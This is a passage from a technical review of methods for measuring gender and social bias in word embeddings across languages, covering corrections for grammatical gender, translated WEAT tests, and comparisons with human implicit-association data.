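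Word frequency can also reveal gender. "Delle" has two masculine equivalents, the common "dei" and the rarer "degli". If the program always converts "delle" to "degli", feminine nouns appear with the rare article unusually often. A first attempt in Italian made all neighbouring words masculine without allowing for this, and closed only 35.42% of the gap. In German, "eine" (a) is nearly always feminine but has a rare masculine reading, so a program that looks for feminine words to convert may leave it unchanged.

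The treatment also improved the vectors slightly. Their agreement with human similarity ratings rose on both test sets in both languages, for example from 0.548 to 0.577 on one Italian set. Among the ten nearest neighbours of "vaso" (jar, masculine), the feminine words "ciotola" (bowl) and "brocca" (pitcher) replaced the masculine words "vassoio" (tray) and "coperchio" (cover), which are less close to "jar" in meaning.

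However, this remedy removes too much for a study of stereotypes. The Italian conversion list includes the pronouns "lui" and "lei", so after conversion to the feminine, a sentence about a male nurse and one about a female nurse contain the same pronoun. The method does not change neighbouring nouns, so words such as "madre" (mother) remain, but it removes much of the evidence about who does which job.

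McCurdy and Serbetçi's results suggest this happens in practice. Lemmatizing the whole corpus reduced the masculine–feminine statistic to below 0.2 in German and Spanish, as intended. But it also reduced the career–family bias in English, which has no noun classes to remove. They had changed "she" to "he" in the English text, so at least part of the reduction probably came from losing real information about women and men. Lemmatizing articles and adjectives while keeping personal pronouns would be a better compromise for bias research, though adjectives that describe people would still lose their gender.

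### Subtracting grammar from the gender direction

Zhou and colleagues corrected the gender direction rather than changing the text. They computed two directions from ready-made Spanish and French fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia.

To find the semantic direction, which is meant to capture male and female meaning, Zhou and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the differences between paired words such as "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man), as in English. The grammatical direction is meant to capture noun class and comes from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most of these have no partner in the other class, so the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the averages of two labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. It correctly classified 92% of the Spanish nouns and 83% of the French nouns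 left out of the calculation. Spanish may be easier because fastText uses letter sequences and many feminine Spanish nouns end in "a".

The two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.389, because words such as "mujer" are feminine in both meaning and grammar. Zhou and colleagues remove the overlap with

d(s) = d − (d · g) g,

where d is the semantic direction before correction, g is the grammatical direction with length 1, and d(s) is the corrected semantic direction. The product d · g says how far d leans towards g, and subtracting that amount of g leaves a direction at right angles to it.

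Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first stands for female meaning and the second for feminine grammar, and negative values stand for male meaning and masculine grammar. Let g = (0, 1) and d = (0.92, 0.39), which overlap about as much as the real directions do. Then d · g = 0.39, and the corrected direction is (0.92, 0.39) − (0, 0.39) = (0.92, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The table gives the scores of four Spanish nouns with invented vectors.

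| Noun | Vector | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mesa (table) | (0, 0.6) | 0.23 | 0 |
| libro (book) | (0, −0.6) | −0.23 | 0 |
| doctora (female doctor) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| doctor (male doctor) | (−0.3, −0.6) | −0.51 | −0.30 |

The table and the book lose their gender, while the two words for doctors keep the part that comes from meaning.

The result depends on how well the grammatical direction, g, separates grammatical gender from meaning. Zhou and colleagues give "woman" as an example of the nouns they used to find g, and such words also carry female meaning. In the example, that might turn g into (0.20, 0.98). The corrected direction, which must be at right angles to g, would become (0.98, −0.20). "Mesa" would then score −0.12, so the feminine noun for "table" would lean male. Learning g only from nouns for things should reduce this error.

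Researchers can check whether grammatical gender remains after the correction by comparing the average scores of masculine and feminine nouns for things, which should be about equal. Zhou and colleagues plot a small selection of these nouns, including "map" and "spoon", and most lie near zero on the corrected direction. Spanish also has nouns such as "persona" (person), which is feminine whoever it refers to. If "persona" scored clearly female before the correction and near zero after it, that would be good evidence that the method also removes grammatical gender from words for people.

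### Are "doctor" and "doctora" symmetrical?

After the correction, a female score for "doctora" still isn't bias, because the word means a female doctor. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether the two forms lean equally far to their own sides. For an occupation with two forms, their measure is

bias = | |s(doctor)| − |s(doctora)| |,

where s is the ordinary WEAT association with male and female words. For the name of a thing, the measure is simply |s|.

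This test uses the original word vectors, without subtracting the grammatical direction, but it can still work because the effect of grammar should largely cancel out. Suppose that grammar and definition together shift "doctora" by k toward the female side and "doctor" by k toward the male side, and that the occupation itself shifts both forms by t. With female as positive, their associations are t + k and t − k. If k > |t|, their distances from zero differ by (k + t) − (k − t) = 2t. For example, with k = 0.4 and t = 0.1, the forms score 0.5 and −0.3, and the measure is 0.2.

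The assumption that grammatical gender shifts both forms equally is doubtful. Spanish writers use "doctor" for a man but also for a doctor of unknown sex, and "doctores" for a mixed group, much as Chinese writers use 他. "Doctora" refers only to women. The masculine form should therefore be closer to zero than the feminine form for nearly every occupation, whatever the stereotype. Zhou and colleagues found that feminine forms were generally further from zero. They call this bias, and it is unequal treatment in the language, but it isn't evidence of what people think about doctors in particular.

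The ranking of occupations is more useful, because a shift that affects all of them equally doesn't change it. To rank them, Zhou and colleagues kept the sign of the difference. The Spanish scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the English ones. "Nurse" and "mathematician" each leaned toward the same gender in both languages, while "chef" leaned toward a different gender in each.

To reduce the asymmetry, they moved the two forms of each occupation along the corrected direction until both were equally far from zero. The version that worked best overall first debiased the English vectors, then aligned the Spanish or French ones to them. The table shows its results. The first row sums the associations of all the masculine forms and of all the feminine forms before comparing the two totals.

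| Measure | Spanish before | Spanish after | French before | French after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of the two forms | 3.69 | 0.31 | 2.34 | 0.24 |
| Translation score, masculine | 0.694 | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.639 |
| Translation score, feminine | 0.207 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.313 |

Before correction, the asymmetry per occupation was about 0.06 in Spanish and 0.10 in French. The Spanish total in the first row is larger only because it covers 58 occupations, compared with 23 for French.

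The asymmetry fell by about 90% in both languages, but this is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the test measures almost the same distances that the correction makes equal for the two forms.

The translation scores are a more independent check. The program completes analogies such as "good is to doctor as *buena* is to what?", where "buena" is the feminine form of "good" in Spanish and the right answer is "doctora". It scores 1 if the right answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. The correction narrowed the gap between scores for masculine and feminine answers by 39% in Spanish and 33% in French, but feminine forms remained much harder to find.

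Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other traces of bias may remain. They couldn't use Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, because masculine and feminine forms would cluster for grammatical reasons even without stereotypes.

### One score for a word with two forms

Comparing a Spanish or German occupation with an English one usually requires a single number, and the way of averaging can decide whether the result is male or female. In the nine-language study, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues scored German "Wissenschaftler" (male scientist) at −0.06 and "Wissenschaftlerin" (female scientist) at 0.32, with positive meaning female. A plain average gives

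(−0.06 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.13,

which makes "scientist" a female occupation. But the masculine form occurs 32,467 times in German Wikipedia and the feminine form only 1,354 times. If each form counts in proportion to its use, the result is

(−0.06 × 32,467 + 0.32 × 1,354) / (32,467 + 1,354) = −0.04.

Chen, Mahoney and colleagues recommend the weighted average. The plain average often made occupations look too female, and it made the gendered languages resemble each other but not English or Farsi. With weighting, most of the languages showed similar patterns. This similarity is a reasonable argument for weighting if the languages really have similar biases, but the study was partly meant to find out whether they do.

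Weighting also combines how often each form occurs with which words it appears near. If p is the feminine form's share of all uses, the weighted score for "scientist" is −0.06 + 0.38p. In German Wikipedia p is only 4%, so the strong female lean of "Wissenschaftlerin" has hardly any effect. The score reaches zero when p is about 16%. An encyclopedia that used the two forms equally often would score 0.13 and appear biased towards women, even if neither vector changed. A score near zero doesn't necessarily show neutrality, because it can also occur when the feminine form is rare and leans strongly female.

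The counts also don't measure how many men and women the text mentions, because some of the 32,467 uses of "Wissenschaftler" refer to mixed groups or to scientists in general.

Words with several meanings make weighting worse. In a weighted score for Spanish "musician", seven-eighths of the weight would go to "música", which mostly means "music". In a weighted score for Arabic "teacher", about 94% would go to the feminine form, which also means "school". This may help explain why the plain average over all Spanish occupation words leans male while the weighted average leans female.

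Reporting the masculine score, the feminine score and the share of each form separately is safer than averaging the scores, because readers can then see whether two languages differ in how often they mention women or in what they associate with them. Some Spanish occupation words, such as "periodista" (journalist), need no averaging because they have one form for both sexes. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues found that some words of this kind leaned male and others female, while every feminine form leaned female and every masculine form leaned male. A bias test limited to single-form words would cover fewer occupations, and the article before "periodista" ("el" or "la") would still show whether writers mean a man or a woman.

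### Checking the correction against people

None of these methods shows by itself that the corrected scores are closer to people's real associations. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages Requires Disentangling Grammatical Gender Signals*, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) found that embeddings learn the link between a noun and its grammatical gender. After they separated out this grammatical signal, WEAT results agreed better with measurements of people's implicit bias in different countries.

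This is a better test than symmetry because the correction doesn't use the data about people. But countries and languages don't correspond one to one, since Spanish text can come from Mexico or Argentina as well as Spain. Better agreement across a few countries also can't show that the correction is right for any particular word. That would require ratings of individual words, like the Chinese adjective ratings in AGSS.

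### Contextual models in Spanish and French

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, June 2026) extended the approach to language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. Xiao and Li had a language model propose common nouns, removed by hand all those for people, animals and occupations, and kept almost 6,000 nouns in each language, half masculine and half feminine. Removing nouns for people keeps "woman" from influencing the grammatical direction. The researchers placed each noun in ten short, neutral template sentences and collected real sentences from Wikipedia.

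They computed the grammatical direction in three ways: by linear discriminant analysis, as in Zhou and colleagues, by a support vector machine (another method for separating two labelled groups), and by subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one. They then removed each direction from the word vectors and calculated two scores. Noun reduction is the proportional decrease in the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things. Occupation preservation is the share of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress) that remains. Both should be close to 1. The last column gives their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

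| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the simplest method is the best, and that grammatical gender is a general shift between two groups of words. But the first score favours that method by construction. The method removes the direction of the difference between the two groups' averages from every vector, which makes the averages identical. The gap will also be small for new nouns if their averages are similar to those of the original nouns. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates the groups relative to their spread. This is usually a different direction, so removing it leaves some of the gap.

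Still, the low score for linear discriminant analysis suggests that masculine and feminine nouns may also keep different averages on the corrected direction in Zhou and colleagues' static method. The contextual results don't show how large that difference would be in static Spanish vectors, but the comparison of averages described above would.

The choice between template sentences and real ones seems to matter much less than the choice of method. Xiao and Li also report that templates give better results. For noun reduction this is true in all six combinations of language and model, though by less than two percentage points. For the combined score, real sentences did better in three of the six, and the averages are almost equal (0.882 for templates and 0.876 for real sentences, without weighting the nouns). Giving less weight to nouns with a strong male or female association generally didn't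 help.

The occupation score also can't separate definition from stereotype. It measures whether the difference between "actor" and "actriz" survives, but that difference includes both the definition of the words and any stereotype about actors. The study shows that most of the grammatical signal can be removed without erasing gender from words for people, but it doesn't measure how biased the models are afterwards.

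### Is grammatical gender only noise?

All these corrections treat the female score of "zuppa" as an error. But some psychologists argue that grammatical gender affects how people think about things. If they are right, removing its effect from the embeddings could also remove an association that speakers actually have.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Boroditsky and Schmidt in which German speakers described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives and Spanish speakers used stereotypically masculine ones. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German (die Brücke) and masculine in Spanish (el puente). *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel* (2014) reports that two different tasks failed to reproduce this kind of result, and concludes that the original was either a fluke or due to an undocumented detail of the procedure.

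Later findings are mixed. *Grammatical Gender Influences Semantic Categorization and Implicit Cognition in Polish* supports an influence but notes that effects may depend on the task. *The Influence of Grammatical Gender on Object Conceptualization Is Weak and Language-Dependent* bases the conclusion in its title on three word-association experiments. *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars* quotes a review of 43 pieces of research that called the influence "strongly task- and context-dependent". It also cites a finding that the sex of 78% of personifications in visual art follows grammatical gender. A painter who depicts Justice or Death as a person has to choose a sex and can easily take it from the grammar, while people who aren't asked to choose a sex may not think of one.

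*On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) found a significant relationship in large corpora of six languages between the gender of nouns for things and the adjectives that describe them. Grammatical gender may influence how speakers think of things, but the nouns' meanings could also explain both their genders and their adjectives. If a language happened to have many masculine nouns for tools and many feminine ones for fabrics, "heavy" would occur more with masculine nouns and "soft" with feminine ones, even if no speaker thought of a hammer as male.

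Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tried to separate these explanations in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They collected pairs of nouns and adjectives from Wikipedia and reduced the adjectives to dictionary forms, so agreement endings couldn't affect the result. They represented each noun's meaning with a vector trained on lemmatized text without adjectives. Then they estimated how the choice of adjectives would change if the nouns kept their meanings but had a different gender:

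P(adjective | gender set to g) = Σ P(adjective | g, meaning) × P(meaning),

where the sum runs over the meanings of all the nouns. Averaging over the same meanings for each gender prevents tools from counting only as masculine and fabrics only as feminine.

The result is in bits, a measure of how much knowing the gender reduces uncertainty about the adjective. The reduction was between 0.24 and 0.55 bits before the adjustment for meaning and below 0.001 bits in every language after it. A second set of meaning vectors, built from dictionaries of related words instead of running text, gave even smaller values. An earlier paper, *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019), also found no sign in nine languages that gender influences how people use nouns for things.

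Poor meaning vectors can't easily explain the drop. As Stańczak and colleagues point out, the adjusted and unadjusted values would be the same if the vectors contained no information about gender. A more serious problem is that a noun normally has only one gender in a language. "Puente" never appears in the corpus as a feminine noun with the same meaning, so the model's estimate has to rely on similar nouns that are feminine. The study also covers fewer than 1,000 common nouns per language and uses text from Wikipedia, where writers rarely describe bridges as elegant or strong, so it could easily miss an effect in poetry or conversation.

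*Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages* (Onnis and Lim, 2024) interprets the vectors differently. Onnis and Lim found that in 26 gendered languages, nouns for things lie closer to the word for "male" or "female" that matches their grammatical gender. They propose that this association is part of the nouns' meaning, and that speakers could learn it from how the words are used, without ever experiencing a spoon as masculine or feminine. But agreement alone would produce the same pattern in the vectors, as it does for "zuppa", so the pattern can't show whether Italian speakers learn anything about soup from its feminine article.

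For measuring social bias, the evidence favours removing the effect of grammatical gender from the scores of nouns for objects. Agreement clearly affects these scores, and any influence of grammatical gender on speakers is small or limited to certain tasks. Researchers could test whether gender also affects what people write about objects by training vectors on text in which the neighbouring words are all put in one gender or in dictionary form. If German "Brücke" (feminine) still leaned further to the female side than Spanish "puente" (masculine), the difference would have to come from what people write about bridges rather than from word endings.

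## Translating a test and comparing scores between languages

Most WEAT word lists come from American psychology experiments, so even after correcting for grammar, a researcher who wants to use them in Turkish or Chinese has to decide what to do with each word. It is harder to determine whether a score of 1.8 in one language and 1.2 in another reflects any difference between the people who speak them.

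### Which of the ten English tests survive

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues published ten tests. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated them into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish. Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, covered 24 languages in the WEATHub dataset, including Chinese, Bengali, Thai and two varieties of Kurdish. Both teams kept the same six tests.

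| Test | Targets | Attributes | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | Yes |
| 2 | Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | Yes |
| 3–5 | European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | No |
| 6 | Male names, female names | Career, family | Yes |
| 7 | Mathematics, arts | Male, female | Yes |
| 8 | Science, arts | Male, female | Yes |
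| 9 | Mental illness, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | Yes |
| 10 | Names of younger people, names of older people | Pleasant, unpleasant | No |

Lauscher and Glavaš dropped a test if more than 20% of the words in any of its lists had no vector in the new language, though their wording could also mean that they dropped it if fewer than 20% had a vector. They dropped Tests 3, 4, 5 and 10 under this rule because most of the American names in them are too rare in other languages. Mukherjee and colleagues dropped the same tests because the contrast between European American and African American names has little relevance outside the United States, and because they found the age category too vague to use in other languages.

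The second reason is stronger. With enough Croatian text, "Jamel" would get a vector and the test would run, but it would measure how Croatian writers describe black Americans, not how they describe Croatia's own minorities.

Lauscher and Glavaš kept Test 6, although it has the same weakness. They left its English names unchanged because names like Paul and Lisa are common enough in other languages to have vectors. In Turkish Wikipedia, however, most people called Paul or Lisa are presumably foreigners, so the Turkish effect size of 1.85 may come largely from articles about British and American careers. Names such as Mustafa and Zeynep, which Caglidil and colleagues used in their Turkish tests, avoid this problem.

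### What translators change

Both teams started with machine translation and asked native speakers to correct it. When a translated word had male and female forms, such as German "Freund" and "Freundin" (male and female friend), they included both so that choosing one would not create a bias.

Mukherjee and colleagues also asked each annotator for five extra local words per category. The Greek annotator added "anemone" to the flowers and the Danish one added "chamomile" and "rose hip". The lists then had different lengths, so the team compared the average association of each target list instead of the sum. Most languages had at least two annotators, but some had only one.

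The team also compared its human-translated lists, without the extra local words, with unedited output from Google Translate. The human translations gave larger effect sizes more often, and in Korean they did so in all six tests. We would expect this if mistranslated words add noise, which usually pulls an effect towards zero. But a larger effect doesn't prove that a list is better. In German, the machine-translated lists showed a significant gender bias, which disappeared when the team used a more careful list with human translations, both gendered forms and the local words. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

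Even a correct translation can make a word list worse. *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2022) gives two Spanish examples. "Blade" became "hoja", which also means a sheet of paper, and "fiddle" and "violin" both became "violín", so the list lost a word. The psychologists who made the English lists chose common words with a single meaning, and translation doesn't preserve either property.

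España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño therefore asked volunteers to write their own lists of 25 flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things, using words common in their culture, instead of translating a test. The main analysis used 82 such sets in nine languages. The results varied greatly between speakers of the same language. With one set of English vectors, three of five American volunteers' lists gave an effect compatible with zero for flowers and insects, even though this test was supposed to capture a universal preference.

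A single translated list is therefore only one of many possible lists for a language. When the researchers took the median over several native lists, the languages also differed less from each other than they had with the translated lists. Some of the apparent difference between languages probably came from which words happened to be on the list. Nobody in this study wrote new lists for gender and careers, where the volunteers' choices might vary even more.

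### Prejudices that the English tests lack

A translated test covers only the prejudices its American designers thought of. Gamboa and colleagues collected examples of categories missing from such tests. Tests made in India add caste. A Chinese test adds disease and household registration, the system that ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. A Korean test adds pregnancy, family structure and marital status. When adapting tests from English, researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality.

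Stereotypes need the same attention even when both cultures share the category. Researchers building a Korean test replaced rugby with basketball. A French team removed items linking gay people to the colour pink and to skill in cooking, because French readers wouldn't recognise the stereotypes. Another group held workshops with women in rural India and learned that they associated men with curiosity and women with reserve, which a translated list would have missed.

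To add a test for a prejudice to WEAT, a researcher first establishes from local research or from speakers that the prejudice exists, then looks for words that identify the group and checks that they are frequent and have few other meanings. To test for prejudice based on household registration, one could compare how closely 外地人 (people from elsewhere) and 本地人 (locals) are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. 农民工 (rural migrant worker) would be a worse choice than 外地人 because it names a kind of job as well as a group. Words for hard or dangerous work would be close to it even if the embeddings were trained on sympathetic reporting.

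Mukherjee and colleagues took this approach for caste, religion and rural occupations in seven languages used in India. They used surnames, which often reveal a person's caste or religion. The table shows the significant results on these subjects for vectors from a multilingual language model. A negative value means the reverse of the expected prejudice.

| Language | What the test compares with adjectives | Effect size |
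|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Religious terms | 0.97 |
| Hindi | Surnames | 1.41 |
| Bengali | Religious terms | −1.18 |
| Punjabi | Caste names | −1.22 |
| Urdu | Caste names | −1.11 |
| Urdu | Urban and rural occupations | 1.00 |

The expected prejudices came from earlier research on Hindi, and only the Hindi results and one Urdu result go in the expected direction. This is not surprising for Bengali, because the test looks for a link between Muslims and negative adjectives, and most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, where Muslims are the majority. Using a Hindi test for Bengali is a smaller version of the mistake of using an American test for Hindi.

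Chance may also explain some of the results in the table. Including two significant results on gender, the study lists eight results from six kinds of test. If the team ran all six in all seven languages, it ran 42 tests. With a 5% threshold in each direction, about four of them should come out significant even if no prejudice existed.

Readers can only judge such choices if researchers write them down. Gamboa and colleagues examined 124 benchmarks. For 45 of them (36%), the researchers explicitly documented their cultural choices. For another 65 (52%), they involved local annotators, experts or crowd workers but didn't record what those people changed or why. For the remaining 14 (11%), they paid no attention to culture. Readers have no way to find out whether the tests in the second group are good.

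### Seventy years of social groups in the *People's Daily*

Researchers who design a study for Chinese from the start can choose their own groups. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (Ma, Peng and Zhu, 2025) traces ten groups through the *People's Daily* from 1950 to 2019, using about 10 million words a year. The groups form five pairs: women and men, ethnic minorities and Han Chinese, young and old, poor and rich, and thin and fat. Several words represent each group, and those for women include 女性 (female), 姑娘 (young lady) and 妻子 (wife).

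Ma and colleagues trained separate skip-gram vectors for each decade and each year. They took 465 words for character traits from a database in which Chinese speakers had rated words as pleasant or unpleasant. For each trait they computed WEAT's association score, with words for women and words for men as the two attribute lists, and averaged it over the decades. The ten traits with the highest scores are the most typical of women compared with men. The score for women is the average pleasantness of these ten traits, which the researchers call valence. They scored the other groups the same way.

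| Pair | Valence of the first group | Valence of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 1.24 | −0.22 |
| Ethnic minorities, Han Chinese | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Young, old | 1.37 | −1.44 |
| Poor, rich | 0.41 | −1.53 |
| Thin, fat | 1.41 | −1.40 |

A group can have a high valence score and still be described in condescending terms. The traits for women include "innocent", "quiet" and "gentle", and those for men include "decisive" and "pragmatic" as well as "self-righteous". The minorities score high because of words such as "simple" and "unsophisticated". A test limited to pleasant and unpleasant words would have missed the condescension toward women and the minorities.

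The scores for age, ethnicity and body type kept the same order in every decade, but the scores for gender did not. The valence for women was about 1.7 in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to −0.57 in the 1970s and recovered to 1.32 in the 1990s. By the 2010s it was 0.66, below the 1.08 for men. In the yearly vectors, a group's associations with the traits usually correlated above 0.8 from one year to the next, but during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) their correlations with other periods dropped below 0.4.

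The break looks reliable because it is based on the whole set of traits. The valence scores are much less reliable because each is based on only ten words. For Han Chinese, the score for the whole period is −0.09, yet the scores for the separate decades all lie between −1.01 and −1.65. A different top ten can evidently change the score by more than a full point.

The 1970s list for women includes 忠孝 (loyal and filial), 忠义 (loyal and righteous) and 中庸 (the Confucian ideal of moderation) alongside "evil" and "shameless". The newspaper was campaigning against Confucius in the mid-1970s, so it probably used these words as accusations, while present-day raters may see them as virtues. Ma and colleagues checked in a historical dictionary that each trait had kept its meaning, but a dictionary is unlikely to record a reversal that lasted a few years.

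They also compare their results with published studies of American text, which portrays the rich more favorably and minorities less favorably than the Chinese text does. They attribute the difference partly to socialist ideology, which is plausible. But the Chinese text comes from a party newspaper, which they acknowledge may not reflect everyday speech, so the difference could be due to the type of publication rather than the country.

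### Why two languages can have different scores

That ambiguity affects nearly every comparison between languages. The next table has some of the effect sizes that Lauscher and Glavaš obtained with fastText vectors from seven editions of Wikipedia. An asterisk marks a result that isn't statistically significant.

| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
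| Flowers–insects | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Instruments–weapons | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Career–family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Mathematics–arts | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | −0.88 |
| Science–arts | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | 1.72 |

Turkish has the highest score for science and the lowest for mathematics, where the stereotype is reversed. It is hard to imagine a society that associates science so strongly with men and mathematics so strongly with women. At least four things can produce differences like these.

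The first is society, which the researcher hopes to measure. People who live differently or hold different views may write differently about women and men.

The corpus also affects the scores. When Lauscher and Glavaš trained GloVe on English tweets instead of English Wikipedia, the mathematics–arts effect fell from 1.2 to −0.2. That drop equals most of the gap between Spanish and Turkish in the table, even though the language stayed the same. The size of the corpus matters too. Croatian and Turkish have the smallest of the seven Wikipedias and also the lowest scores for instruments and weapons. Speakers of these two languages are unlikely to be fonder of weapons, so the vectors may be poorer, which would lower the gender scores too.

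Grammatical gender can add to a stereotype or hide it. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that German text is less biased, because German scores are low even though German Wikipedia is large. But "Wissenschaft" (science), "Physik", "Chemie" and "Astronomie" are all feminine nouns, while "Tanz" (dance) and "Roman" (novel) are masculine. Gender agreement would pull the science words towards the female side and cancel part of the stereotype. This can't fully explain the low scores, because most of the Spanish science words are feminine too and Spanish scores 1.16. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023), which tests language models, warns that comparing gendered languages such as Italian with English or Chinese "will not be fair".

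The last is the word list, with its foreign names, ambiguous translations and missing entries.

The training method can also change a score, though researchers can at least use the same method for every language. On English Wikipedia, the science–arts effect was 0.39 with CBOW and 1.30 with fastText. Mukherjee and colleagues found that scores for Chinese and Japanese were clearly positive with vectors from the inner layers of a language model, but mixed or negative with fastText.

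### Scores from text and tests on people in 25 languages

In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested whether scores from text are related to what speakers think or depend only on the corpus, grammar and word list. They used results from 657,335 volunteers in 39 countries who had taken the career–family version of the Implicit Association Test, the model for WEAT. They averaged the scores for each country, adjusting for the participants' age and sex and for the order of the tasks.

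They then had native speakers translate the words into the main language of each country and ran the career–family WEAT on fastText vectors, using words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names. In languages with gendered nouns, they compared words of the same gender, such as Spanish "hombre" (man) with "niños" (male children) and "mujer" (woman) with "niñas" (female children). This removes some of the effect of grammar on the score.

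Speakers of languages with a stronger career–family association in text tended to have a stronger implicit association. The correlation was 0.48 for vectors from Wikipedia and 0.50 for vectors from film and television subtitles. The Wikipedia correlation rose to 0.60 when Lewis and Lupyan used only articles originally written in each language. This is consistent with the idea that translated articles may obscure real differences between languages because they share their content with the originals.

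With only 25 languages, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.74. Several of the languages, such as Danish, Swedish and Norwegian, are closely related and spoken in similar societies, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Countries with older populations had stronger implicit associations, but age explains little of the result. The published correlations imply that holding median age constant lowers the correlation of 0.48 only to about 0.43.

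The volunteers took the test in English even where English wasn't the local language. Lewis and Lupyan reasonably argue that this makes an effect of the local language harder to find, but it also limits the sample to people who know English. The volunteers were also asked directly how they associated careers and families with men and women, and their answers did not correlate reliably with the text scores.

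Lewis and Lupyan also found that speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender did not have reliably stronger implicit associations than speakers of the other 13. The interval around that difference is wide enough to include a large effect, so the result is inconclusive. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found more gender prejudice in gendered languages than in 17 genderless ones. The two results are compatible because that study measured prejudice in text, where grammar can affect the score directly, while Lewis and Lupyan compared people.

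Job titles showed a clearer pattern. Lewis and Lupyan counted how many of 20 occupations had different words for men and women in each language, such as "waiter" and "waitress". Speakers of languages with a larger share of such pairs tended to have stronger implicit associations (r = 0.57). They take this as a hint that language influences people, since vocabulary changes slowly and doesn't depend on what any particular text is about.

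They write that languages with more gendered job titles also had stronger career–gender associations in text, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.77. In their table of results, however, those figures are for how strongly the job titles themselves lean to either sex. That correlation is nearly automatic, because a word like "waitress" is female by definition. The correlations with the career–gender association are only 0.28 for subtitles and 0.18 for Wikipedia, and neither is significant. Gendered job titles may still influence people, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so by strengthening the link between men and careers in text.

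The study can't establish the direction of influence between the texts and the test scores. Lupyan told Carnegie Mellon University that the results are correlational but that their persistence under various controls "does suggest a causal influence". But a culture with strong stereotypes could equally well produce both the texts and the scores.

### Comparisons that can separate the causes

A study can separate the effects of society, corpus, grammar and word list on bias scores only if it holds some of them constant. The table lists designs that do this.

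| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of the same texts | The content | Grammar, word list, translators' choices |
| Equal amounts of similar text in each language | Size and type of corpus | Society, grammar, word list |
| One language in two countries | Grammar, word list | Society, remaining differences between the corpora |
| Many word lists for one language | Society, corpus, grammar | Word list |
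| Rank order of words within each language | Anything that shifts or stretches all scores equally | Causes that affect single words |

McCurdy and Serbetçi used the first design, with subtitles of the same films in four languages. They measured a much stronger career–family bias in German than in Spanish. Because the films were the same, a difference between German and Spanish society is unlikely to explain this, except through its influence on the translators. German also had the highest result of their four languages but the lowest of the seven in the Wikipedia study. The two studies used different statistics, but a stable national difference should not produce such different rankings.

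Parallel text is therefore useful for exposing false differences between languages, but it is bad for finding real ones because the content comes from the same source. The subtitles of Hollywood films, for example, mostly reflect Hollywood's attitudes, whatever language they are in.

Training on equal amounts of similar text in each language avoids this. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño cut the web text for each of their nine languages to 1.7 billion words and trained every set of vectors with the same settings. The effects still varied between languages, so differences in corpus size can't have been the only cause.

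Lewis and Lupyan also used the third design, which best isolates the effect of society. They trained vectors on equal amounts of British and American English and compared them with results from 27,045 sessions of implicit tests on 31 subjects, from careers and families to winter and summer. When one country's text had the stronger association, its participants tended to have it too. The correlation across the subjects was modest, at 0.3, but grammar and translation can't explain it. This design would suit Chinese well, with text from the mainland, Taiwan and Singapore, provided the researcher converts it all to one script and replaces the regional words.

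Putting two languages into one vector space puts all distances on the same scale, but the alignment also changes the bias that the researcher wants to compare. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) found that the measured bias depends on which language the others are aligned to. Lauscher and Glavaš found that the effects in a shared space generally fall between those of its two languages.

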